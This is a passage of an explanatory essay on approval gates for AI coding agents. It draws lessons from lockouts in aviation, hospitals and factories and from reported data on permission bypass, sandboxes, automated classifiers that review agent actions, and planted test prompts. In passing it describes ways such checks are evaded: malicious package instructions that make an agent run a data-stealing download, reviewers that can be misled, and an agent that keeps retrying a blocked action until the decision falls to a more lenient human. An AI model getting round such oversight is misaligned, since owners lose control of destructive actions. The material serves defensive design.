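To approve the deletion, the owner now has to type "production 640000", which is hard to do without looking at the two facts that make the deletion dangerous. Pressing Enter or typing "test 200" from memory does nothing. The gate has to get both facts from the database itself, because an agent that is mistaken about the server would put the mistake in the prompt. The gate should also disable pasting, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did.

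The owner could still copy both values without thinking, or could read them and wrongly decide that the deletion is fine, like the people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software. To prevent copying, the gate can ask the owner for the expected values before it shows the real ones. It displays that the agent wants to delete old sessions, and asks which environment this should happen in and how many rows it should delete at most. If the owner types "test" and "250" but the real values are production and 640,000, the gate blocks the deletion until the owner has looked at the difference.

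This version protects even an owner who types "test 250" every time without thinking against the switch to production. British Railways' Southern Region used the same principle when it made drivers press a button matching the signal's colour. The gate can also store the answers as limits and check them again just before the deletion runs.

Asking first has weaknesses. The owner may be able to copy the answer from the screen if the agent has written "I'll now delete 640,000 rows from production" a few lines up. Owners who get tired of being blocked may start entering a limit of ten million rows. The questions also cover only what the designer thought of. Suppose the agent has the right server and a plausible number of rows but has confused the date a session started with the date it was last used. The owner's answers will match, and the gate will allow the deletion.

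## When lockouts are missing, too strict or bypassed

In the last example, the gate blocks the deletion only until the owner has looked at the mismatch. A designer could instead use a hard stop, a lockout that the person at the control can't override on the spot. Such a lockout could have prevented the 2014 crash of SpaceShipTwo. But at Warsaw in 1993, a hard stop kept an airliner's crew from using braking devices they needed. In hospitals, an almost-hard stop against prescribing a dangerous pair of drugs together delayed treatment for patients. People also disable lockouts that get in their way.

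### A lock that opened too early

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket-powered craft that Scaled Composites was developing to take Virgin Galactic's passengers briefly into space. A carrier aircraft released it at about 46,000 feet, and its rocket then pushed it past the speed of sound (Mach 1). For the return, the crew could swing its twin tail booms up 60 degrees to slow and steady the craft. Scaled called this moving tail the feather, and locks held it down until the crew needed it.

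According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), to raise the feather, a movable tail, the copilot had to release its locks with one handle and then pull another. Unlocking alone was not supposed to move the tail. Close to the speed of sound, however, the air pushed the tail up harder than the feather's actuators could hold it down, so unlocking was enough to raise it. The plan for the test flight on 31 October 2014 was therefore to unlock at Mach 1.4, when the airflow would press the tail down.

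The copilot unlocked the feather at Mach 0.82, just under ten seconds after release. In the NTSB's simulator tests, the craft took between 23 and 26 seconds to reach Mach 1.4, so he was at least 13 seconds early. Neither pilot touched the second handle, but the feather opened and the craft broke apart within four seconds. The copilot died, and the pilot parachuted down with serious injuries.

The handle did have some protection against accidental movement, because a pilot had to push it sideways out of a notch and then down. That might stop an accidental bump, but the copilot moved the handle deliberately and announced "unlocking" as he did. Similarly, a delay at an approval gate that catches stray keystrokes won't necessarily stop a reviewer from deliberately approving too early.

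The procedures and alarms guarded only against unlocking too late, so a pilot who unlocked too early got no warning. Pilots unlocked during the climb to discover a jammed lock while they could still shut down the rocket and glide home. If the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, less than three seconds after Mach 1.4, a caution would appear, and if it was still locked by Mach 1.8, the crew would have to abort the flight. Four days before the accident, the copilot had unlocked late in the simulator and triggered the caution, and the team had discussed it with him.

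The NTSB thought the copilot might have been anxious to avoid an abort. He was also doing three tasks from memory, under vibration and acceleration that he hadn't felt for 18 months. The penalty for lateness may have led him to act early, but this is unproven, since nobody can know what he was thinking. An approval gate could create similar pressure if it cancelled an agent's work whenever the owner took more than ten seconds to answer.

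More training of the same kind would probably not have helped. The copilot had completed 112 simulator runs in the previous three months, and nobody reported him unlocking early in any of them. The simulator didn't model the effects of unlocking early. The pilots' handbook gave the correct speed for unlocking without warning that doing it sooner could destroy the craft. The NTSB found only two documents that had informed the pilots about the forces on the tail, an email from 2010 and a slide from 2011.

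Scaled had analysed the risk of the feather opening by itself and put it within its limit of one in a million. The analysis assumed that the crew would release the locks at the right time, so the feather would open by itself only if both the left and right actuation systems then failed. But if the crew released the locks too early, the feather could open without either system failing. If pilots did this on one flight in 10,000, the risk would be about a hundred times Scaled's limit.

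The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error with catastrophic results. SpaceNews reported that board member Robert Sumwalt said at the hearing that a single point of failure would be unacceptable in a mechanical system, and asked why a human one should be acceptable.

Virgin Galactic took over the test programme and added an electromechanical inhibit that prevents pilots from moving the locks by mistake during critical phases of flight. The crew can override it, but only through actions separate from the normal handle movement. If the inhibit fails, it leaves the handle free. This is reasonable because a feather that couldn't open would make the return much more dangerous. But a failed inhibit gives no more protection than the accident flight had, so the crew need to know when it has failed. Virgin Galactic also introduced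 a spoken challenge and response between the pilots before either moves the handle.

### Braking devices locked out on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The captain supervising the flight and one passenger died.

The aircraft had three means of slowing down after landing. Ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings, destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the A320 kept them locked until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

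- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear leg, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.
- The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. Wheel speed didn't count.
- The brakes, in their normal mode, needed the wheels on both legs to be turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculated.

Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The crew therefore flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A strong tailwind added to their speed over the ground. The pilot leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. Because of the extra speed, the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left leg didn't register contact for another nine seconds. According to a University of Bielefeld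 account, the tyres were also aquaplaning, or sliding on a layer of water, so the wheels didn't spin fast enough to meet the other conditions.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | The right landing gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | The crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | The left landing gear registers contact, which unlocks the spoilers and reversers |
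| 11 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully open |
| 13 | 1,830 m | The wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 m | It hits an embankment |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the first contact and, when they didn't work, asked the other captain to help. The commission found that a crew couldn't override the lockout on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. It recommended that the manufacturer study a way to allow an emergency override.

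A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft first touched down at 87.5 metres per second and later slowed by an average of 2.1 metres per second each second. At that rate, the distance it needed to stop was:

87.5² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 m

The aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left at first contact, so full braking from that moment might have stopped it with about 200 metres to spare. The real margin would have been smaller because braking devices take time to reach full effect and the tyres were sliding on water.

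However, the commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and partly to the aircraft's design. The instruments showed that the tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, and the crew could have climbed away even after first touching the runway. An override would have given them a better chance of stopping, but they would still have landed too fast and too far along the runway.

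The sensors correctly detected that the left leg wasn't carrying enough weight, and the commission thought the crew wrongly believed that both sides were firmly down. But a compressed shock absorber was only a proxy for whether opening the spoilers would be safe. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read between zero and two feet throughout the nine seconds. Opening the spoilers would also have pressed the wheels onto the runway, so the lockout required a condition that the spoilers would have helped to bring about.

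### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. A University of Pennsylvania hospital had its pharmacists phone any clinician who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing both. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), Strom and Schinnar describe a randomised trial, published in 2010, in which they and their colleagues tried a stronger measure.

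The trial began in August 2006 and involved nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals. For half of them, the computer blocked orders for the second drug. They could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or, if the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, by entering a reason in the alert window, which they did seven times. The researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop because of these two routes. The other clinicians continued to get the pharmacist's phone call.

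The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57%). In the comparison group, the computer recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and the response was desirable on 20 of them (13.5%). After statistical adjustment, the alert cut the odds of reordering by 88%. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the two groups still differed at the end.

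The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts had received treatment they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive measure. Two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. According to Penn Medicine, the same board had at first rejected the trial because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

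The trial didn't show that the alert did more harm than good. It measured prescriptions, not bleeding, so nobody knows how many injuries the alert prevented. Its measure of success was also flawed, because it counted wrongly giving up on a necessary drug as a desirable response.

The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It included an instruction to phone the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic. For a patient already taking the antibiotic who needed warfarin, the only instruction was to stop the antibiotic. Two of the four delays involved warfarin, and clinicians may not have known that they could still phone the pharmacy in those cases.

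Harm of this kind seems uncommon in studies of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. It noted this trial and another in which infections after heart surgery rose once an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. But researchers find missed treatment only if they look for it. The Philadelphia team checked for it every month, while most approval gate logs would record a wrongly refused action simply as a refusal.

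### Machine guards that workers defeat

Workers can defeat a lockout by taping down a button, removing a guard or wiring around a sensor. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, investigated how often and why this happened in German workplaces. They found that workers defeated about 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, according to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). DGUV says the figure applies to metalworking machines. It comes from estimates by more than 1,000 safety specialists, not a count on factory floors.

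Workers also defeated protective devices on many newer machines. KANBrief explains that machines often had no safe way to do certain jobs, such as setting up, adjusting or finding a fault. Workers also often bypassed guards because they couldn't see the process properly with the guards in place. DGUV found that in some cases nobody could begin maintenance without bypassing a protective device.

Suppose a machinist has to watch a cutting tool move in order to align it, but the machine stops whenever the guard door opens. The machinist can either give up on the job or bypass the door switch. A slow setup mode that runs with the door open, but only while the machinist holds a button, would let them align the tool without bypassing the switch. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) attributes most tampering to protection that doesn't suit how people operate the machine, and says workers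 come to see such protection as harassment.

DGUV's research institute surveyed about 840 safety specialists for a follow-up study that ended in 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports the specialists' estimate that workers had tampered with more than a quarter of all machines. It also reports about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering, some of them fatal. The earlier study counted protective devices rather than machines, so the two figures can't be compared to see whether tampering has become less common.

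Managers mostly tolerated the tampering. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports that workplaces with more tolerant managers had more tampering and more accidents. The same people estimated all three, and tolerance might result from widespread tampering as well as cause it. Still, a manager who sets a production target that workers can meet only with the guards open has effectively approved the tampering.

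### Agents that run without prompts

Users of coding agents can switch off approval prompts too. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The 62% includes both a single click of "don't ask again", which covers one command, and bypass mode, which lets the agent run nearly anything. The 25% figure for sessions is closer to the German ones, but some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments. It also doesn't include every session in which commands could run without a prompt, because allow-rules can let them through too.

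The reasons resemble those in the factories. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's automated check because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. But while a machinist has to defeat a guard against its maker's wishes, the coding agent's maker supplies the bypass as a setting. A company can therefore find out more easily who uses the bypass, but the bypass is also easier to use.

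A gate's overall protection depends on both how well it works and how often people leave it on. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, then:

overall catch rate = (1 − share of sessions that bypass the gate) × catch rate when the gate is on

The 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment falls to about 10% overall when people bypass the gate in a quarter of sessions. Suppose a company is choosing between two better gates. A strict one catches 80% of dangerous commands but annoys people so much that they bypass it in half their sessions, so it catches 40% overall. A milder one catches 60% and people bypass it in only a tenth of sessions, so it catches 54%. A test that measured the gates only when they were switched on would favour the strict one, even though it catches fewer dangerous commands overall.

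### Testing the condition that matters

The spoilers at Warsaw could unlock on either weight on the landing gear or wheel speed, but neither condition served as a backup for the other because the same landing prevented both. The aircraft was moving fast enough for its wings to keep weight off the wheels, and with so little weight on them, the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up.

Suppose each of two sensors misses a real landing once in 100 landings. If their failures are independent, both miss the same landing once in 10,000. But if wet weather or high speed makes both fail together with probability c, and otherwise each fails independently with probability p, then:

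P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × p²

If each sensor fails independently in 1% of landings and a shared cause makes both fail in 0.2%, both fail about 21 times in 10,000 landings, almost always because of the shared cause. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly improve this. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as the radio altimeter, might help, although it can also read close to zero just before touchdown.

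SpaceShipTwo's speed display shows another way a reading can mislead. Just above Mach 0.8, the display switched from an instrument that measured speed through the air to one that measured speed relative to the earth. The craft was flying into a headwind, so the number dropped from 0.795 to 0.705 in a fraction of a second. The force on the tail depends on speed through the air, so an inhibit that used speed relative to the earth could release the locks too early in a tailwind.

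For an agent, the important condition is often whether anyone could repair the damage. A designer might allow a deletion only if there is a backup, and have the gate check the log to confirm that last night's backup job finished. But that job may have saved an empty file, or stored the data where the agent can also delete it. PocketOS lost its backups together with its database. A better check would restore sample rows from a copy that the agent's credentials can't reach. This takes longer, so the software should run the test restore on a schedule and have the gate check when it last succeeded.

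### When a reading is missing or nobody answers

A gate needs a rule for a missing or contradictory reading. Blocking the action, which engineers call failing closed, suits a deletion that can wait. Allowing it, or failing open, can suit a control that people may need urgently, as with SpaceShipTwo's inhibit. Designers should make this choice, because otherwise it depends on how a programmer happened to handle an error. Firefox, for example, may once have let early clicks through when a start time was missing.

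A gate that fails open should show the owner that it has failed and leave the decision with a person. If the server identity check stops working, the prompt could display "server not verified" instead of a name. It shouldn't show the last known server, because that would make an old result look current.

An approval gate also needs a rule for prompts that nobody answers within the time limit. Treating silence as approval would let an agent run a dangerous command because its owner was away. Refusing is usually better, because the agent can ask again and a missed prompt should only cause a delay. The time limit should be long enough that the owner doesn't have to hurry, and reaching it should not pressure the owner to approve.

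The automated check in Anthropic's Claude Code needs a different kind of fallback, because it can block an agent so often that work stops. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This protects users from a check that keeps making the same mistake. But the agent may be stuck because it keeps trying something dangerous, and the decision then passes to a person who may be much easier to get past than the check. The first manual prompt should therefore list the blocked actions and the reasons for blocking them, so that it doesn't look like an ordinary request.

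### When refusing by default is dangerous

Refusing an action is safe only if nothing bad happens while it is blocked. The Warsaw crew couldn't wait once they had committed to stopping on the runway, and the hospital patients' illnesses continued while an order was blocked.

Whether to refuse an unanswered request depends on the harm on each side. Let p be the chance that running the action would be a mistake, D the damage if it is, and W the harm from waiting if it isn't. Refusing by default is better when:

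p × D > (1 − p) × W

Suppose an agent wants to delete old rows from a production database. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is a mistake, and a mistake would take 1,000 hours of work to repair. The expected loss from running the deletion now is one hour, compared with about half an hour from waiting until morning, so the gate should block it.

In a second case, an agent that monitors the company's systems notices at 2 a.m. that somebody seems to be copying customer records with a stolen access key. It asks to suspend the key, and nobody answers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is mistaken, in which case suspending the key would interrupt a legitimate service and lose four hours. If the theft is real, waiting until morning would lose 200 hours. The expected loss is 0.8 hours from suspending the key and 160 hours from waiting, so refusing the request by default would be a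 serious mistake.

These numbers are guesses, and a real designer would have to guess too. In the second case, the conclusion holds even if the numbers are wrong by a factor of ten. In the first case, a slightly lower chance of a mistake could reverse the conclusion, so the designer should choose refusal mainly because a lost database is so hard to recover.

Attackers can also exploit an automatic response to silence. Someone could fake a theft at 2 a.m. to make the agent shut down the company's service. The response should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse, such as suspending a key rather than deleting it or wiping the server that uses it. The owner also has to agree to the response in advance. That agreement is a standing permission and needs the same limits as any other.

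Refusing an action can become dangerous once the agent has started a job. If it has shut down the old ordering system and needs approval to start the new one, a refusal leaves customers with neither. The gate should come before the shutdown, when a refusal does no harm, and the plan should include a way to restore the old system. Similarly, SpaceShipTwo's pilots unlocked the feather during the climb so that they could find a fault while they could still turn back.

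| Agent's request | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Delete old rows from production | Refuse, and let the agent ask again later |
| Pay an invoice that is due today | Alert a second approver before the deadline, and don't pay without an answer |
| Suspend an access key that somebody appears to be misusing | Suspend it for an hour, alert the person on call, and repeat if necessary |
| Start a new ordering system after shutting down the old one | Restart the old system |

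The third response still needs somebody on call. If it repeated all weekend and nobody replied, a mistaken suspension would keep a legitimate service offline for two days.

### An override for emergencies

Suppose a hard stop forbids agents from deleting anything on the production server. The server's disk then fills up with temporary files, customers can no longer place orders, and the owner wants the agent to clear the files immediately. If the only way to allow this is to turn off the whole gate, the owner will probably do so and may forget to turn it back on.

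An emergency override gives the owner a smaller exception. It should be separate from normal approval so nobody uses it by habit. Overriding SpaceShipTwo's inhibit, for example, takes different actions from moving the handle. For the full disk, the owner could open a separate page, name the server and the folder, and give a reason. The agent must have no access to that page, or it could respond to a hard stop by treating the override as one more step in finishing its task.

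The override should also expire quickly and automatically. It might cover one deletion within the next ten minutes, after which the hard stop returns. The German figures include devices that workers had defeated permanently, and a temporary exception easily becomes permanent if somebody has to end it by hand. For example, Claude Code's automated check has "hard denies", which are actions it never approves, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who needs one of these actions can run the command personally, which makes an exception for that command only, or switch to another mode, which turns off the automated check for everything until the user switches back.

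Some inconvenience discourages casual use of an override, but the override has to be quicker than the harm it is meant to prevent and easier than disabling the gate. Clinicians in the Philadelphia trial could override the alert by phone, a method Penn Medicine describes as deliberately inconvenient, yet patients still waited up to three days. For the full disk, ten seconds of typing would be acceptable, but waiting for a manager who has gone home would not.

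The gate should log each override with the owner's reason, the exact action and what happened afterwards, and notify a colleague at once. Somebody should review each override within a day or two, because a review held only after an accident would miss the overrides that went well by luck. None of these accidents or studies shows whether expiry times or reviews prevent misuse, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

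Reviewers should judge the lockout as well as the person. If owners override a rule 30 times in a month and 28 of those overrides are justified, the rule is blocking ordinary work and the designer should change it. In the disk example, the company could let the agent delete files from the temporary folder and keep the hard stop for everything else. If nobody uses the override, the rule may fit the work well, or people may be switching to bypass mode instead. Reviewers can tell which by checking how many sessions ran with the gate off.

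## Choosing which actions need a person, and testing the gate

People have less reason to turn off a gate that seldom interrupts them, so a designer can start by deciding which actions a person has to see and leave the rest to software. The designer then has to test deliberately whether people catch the dangerous actions that still reach them, because real ones are too rare to show how often people catch them.

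### Working inside a sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted area of a computer where an agent can work freely because the operating system stops it from reaching anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the agent's commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts. The user gets a prompt only when a command needs something outside these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

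The sandbox needs to restrict both network and file system access. Without network restrictions, an agent following malicious instructions could send out any file it can read. It could also use unrestricted file system access to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

Anthropic's documentation warns that even a working sandbox leaves some risk. An agent with any network access can leak data through it, and one that can write to the project folder can damage the code there. One version of the sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools and its connections to other services run outside it.

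A sandbox also enforces only the limits someone has set. If the production server is on the approved list and its password is in the working folder, an agent can delete production rows without anyone's approval. The database owner should therefore leave that server off the list, so that any attempt to reach it goes through the gate.

### Letting software review the rest

When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs to act outside its sandbox, it can ask a second agent instead of the user for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four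 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user got three prompts instead of 720.

The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In separate tests on artificial cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request. It also refused 99.3% of actions from three kinds of attack that used malicious instructions, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included other kinds, such as destructive deletions. The researchers thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewing agent, which never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

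Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files needs no review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the actions it flagged.

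The second stage makes the check much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

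In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user is better placed to catch such mistakes because they know what they meant.

### Which actions should reach a person

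Human review is most useful for actions that nobody can undo or that affect people outside the project. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than twenty rules for what to block, most of which concern these two kinds of harm. The rules cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A designer could use the same list to decide where to put approval gates.

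Some experienced users already keep a person involved in such actions. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use the automated check for most work. One engineer switches it off and verifies each call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. Another has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. A third reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic published these interviews to promote the check, so they are better evidence of what careful users choose than of how safe the choice is.

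For the database agent, the division might look like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read files or run tests in the sandbox | Nobody, because the sandbox limits the damage |
| Edit project files under version control | Nobody in advance, because the owner can undo the edit |
| Connect to a new server or install a package | The automated check |
| Delete production rows, pay an invoice or email customers | The automated check, then a person |
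| Send passwords outside the company | Nobody can approve it on the spot |

Grouping actions can reduce the number of remaining prompts. OpenAI lets Codex users approve either a single action or that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option carries the risks of a standing permission. It is safer to group actions that are already pending, such as deleting 12 temporary tables, in one prompt that lists them all.

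Using one approval for a whole list works well when the items are alike. If the ninth of the 12 tables is on the production server, the owner can easily miss it and approve it with the rest. The gate should first compare the items, take out any that are on a different server or unusual in size, and request approval for those separately.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers saw. The classifier blocked 937 of them. Anthropic reports that testers had approved 800 of those 937, and that testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from these and the testers' 143 total refusals.

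| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company added a person to check everything the classifier allows, and people answered as they did in this test, they would catch 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be between about 2% and 11%. The combined catch rate would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%.

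People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but a smaller share of the 116 that it missed. They would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked harmless to people. A person and a classifier may give less protection together than their separate scores suggest, like the two sensors at Warsaw that failed on the same landing.

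The results look worse if people can overrule the classifier. If each blocked command had gone to the tester for a final decision, and the testers had answered as before, they would have released 800 of the 937, or 85%.

However, the 5% is an estimate for adding a second check to a busy stream of prompts, and the test doesn't show how people would behave at a gate that seldom interrupts them. The testers were answering ordinary prompts throughout a coding session and didn't know what the classifier had decided. Someone who gets three prompts a week, each with an explanation of the risk, might read them much more carefully.

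The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false blocks. With the 0.4% false block rate from the earlier test, the likelihood ratio for an allowed command is about 0.11. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then about one in 9,000 allowed commands is. The false block rate comes from a different test, but a modest error in it would barely change the result.

Anthropic's other evidence also favors the automated check but is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own setting, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models succeeded with the check on. But fewer than one in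 1,000 succeeded even with the permission system bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out on his blog that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of the check could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them steals data. A person reading that command would probably approve it too.

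By November, the automated check had become the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Showing people fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but it can create a different problem, because people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first measured it. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

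Experts show the same pattern at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of mammograms. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but radiologists seem unlikely to try less hard with patients they believe are real.

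*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more likely to say that no target was present, but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else didn't change measurably. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average is probably too high. At an approval gate, the same shift would make reviewers more likely to approve any action, so they would wrongly refuse fewer good actions but also catch a smaller share of bad ones.

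The important number is the share of prompts that are dangerous, and removing prompts can raise or lower it. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the safe ones. A person who reviews everything it allows sees about 9,950 prompts, one of them dangerous, while a person who reviews only what it blocks sees about 49, nine of them dangerous.

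In the first arrangement, the person faces constant prompts, and very few of them are for commands that should be stopped. The second avoids both problems, but the person can only release commands the classifier has blocked, so they can't catch anything it missed. Sending all production changes to a person is a compromise between the two. The person then has a chance to catch the classifier's mistakes where they would do the most harm, without having to review thousands of routine prompts.

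Making people slow down doesn't seem to cure the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short runs of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

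Planted targets may help reviewers find more real ones, as well as measure how many they catch. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter that appeared in a tenth of 250 images. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 images that all contained the letter, and pointed it out after each answer. The students then found more of the ordinary targets, with almost no extra false alarms.

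Detection improved mainly for the kind of target that the researchers planted most. In an experiment with two targets, the one that appeared in 80% of the planted images was detected 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planted deletions might therefore do little to help people notice a leaked password. One image in six was planted, which is too many for a working gate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also provides evidence against planting, because inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

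Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial strengthens the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. This may be because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target. Becker's students got feedback only on planted targets. A gate should therefore tell people whether they caught a planted prompt, but it shouldn't praise them for each routine approval. These experiments mostly involved searching images, and judging a command may work differently.

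### Planted prompts and airport screening

Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for more than twenty years. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a page from the American airport security agency, describes software that adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software shows whether it was a test.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 1.2 million planted-image tests on 728 screeners at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better on the covert tests, so planted-image scores partly reflect the ability to find real items. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, compared with an average of around 90% of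 the planted images by the later years.

One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it was inside a bag.

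A planted prompt should fit the agent's current task. A request to delete production rows is believable during a database clean-up but not while the agent is correcting a web page. Designers can base the prompts on real incidents, use the company's own server names, and show them in the same frame and with the same delay as any other prompt. Before using the prompts, designers can ask a few colleagues to tell them from real ones. If the colleagues do clearly better than guessing, the prompts need more work. Designers should also keep replacing the prompts, since people remember striking ones.

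### Keeping the tests harmless

The dangerous command should exist only as text on the screen, as in Anthropic's test. The planted prompt replaces a real pending action, which waits. Whatever the person answers, the gate should reveal the test and then show the real action in a new prompt. Airport screeners likewise inspect the bag again without the planted image. If the answer to the test also counted for the real action, the person would have approved something they had never seen.

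Refusing a test request can also cause trouble, because an owner who sees an agent trying to delete the production database may shut the agent down, cancel its access keys and wake up colleagues. The gate should therefore show that the request was a test as soon as the owner answers. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was a test when the radiologists tried to file an abnormal report, and kept the fictitious patients out of the official results. The radiologists had agreed beforehand to take part, and people at an approval gate should likewise know that tests happen without knowing when to expect them.

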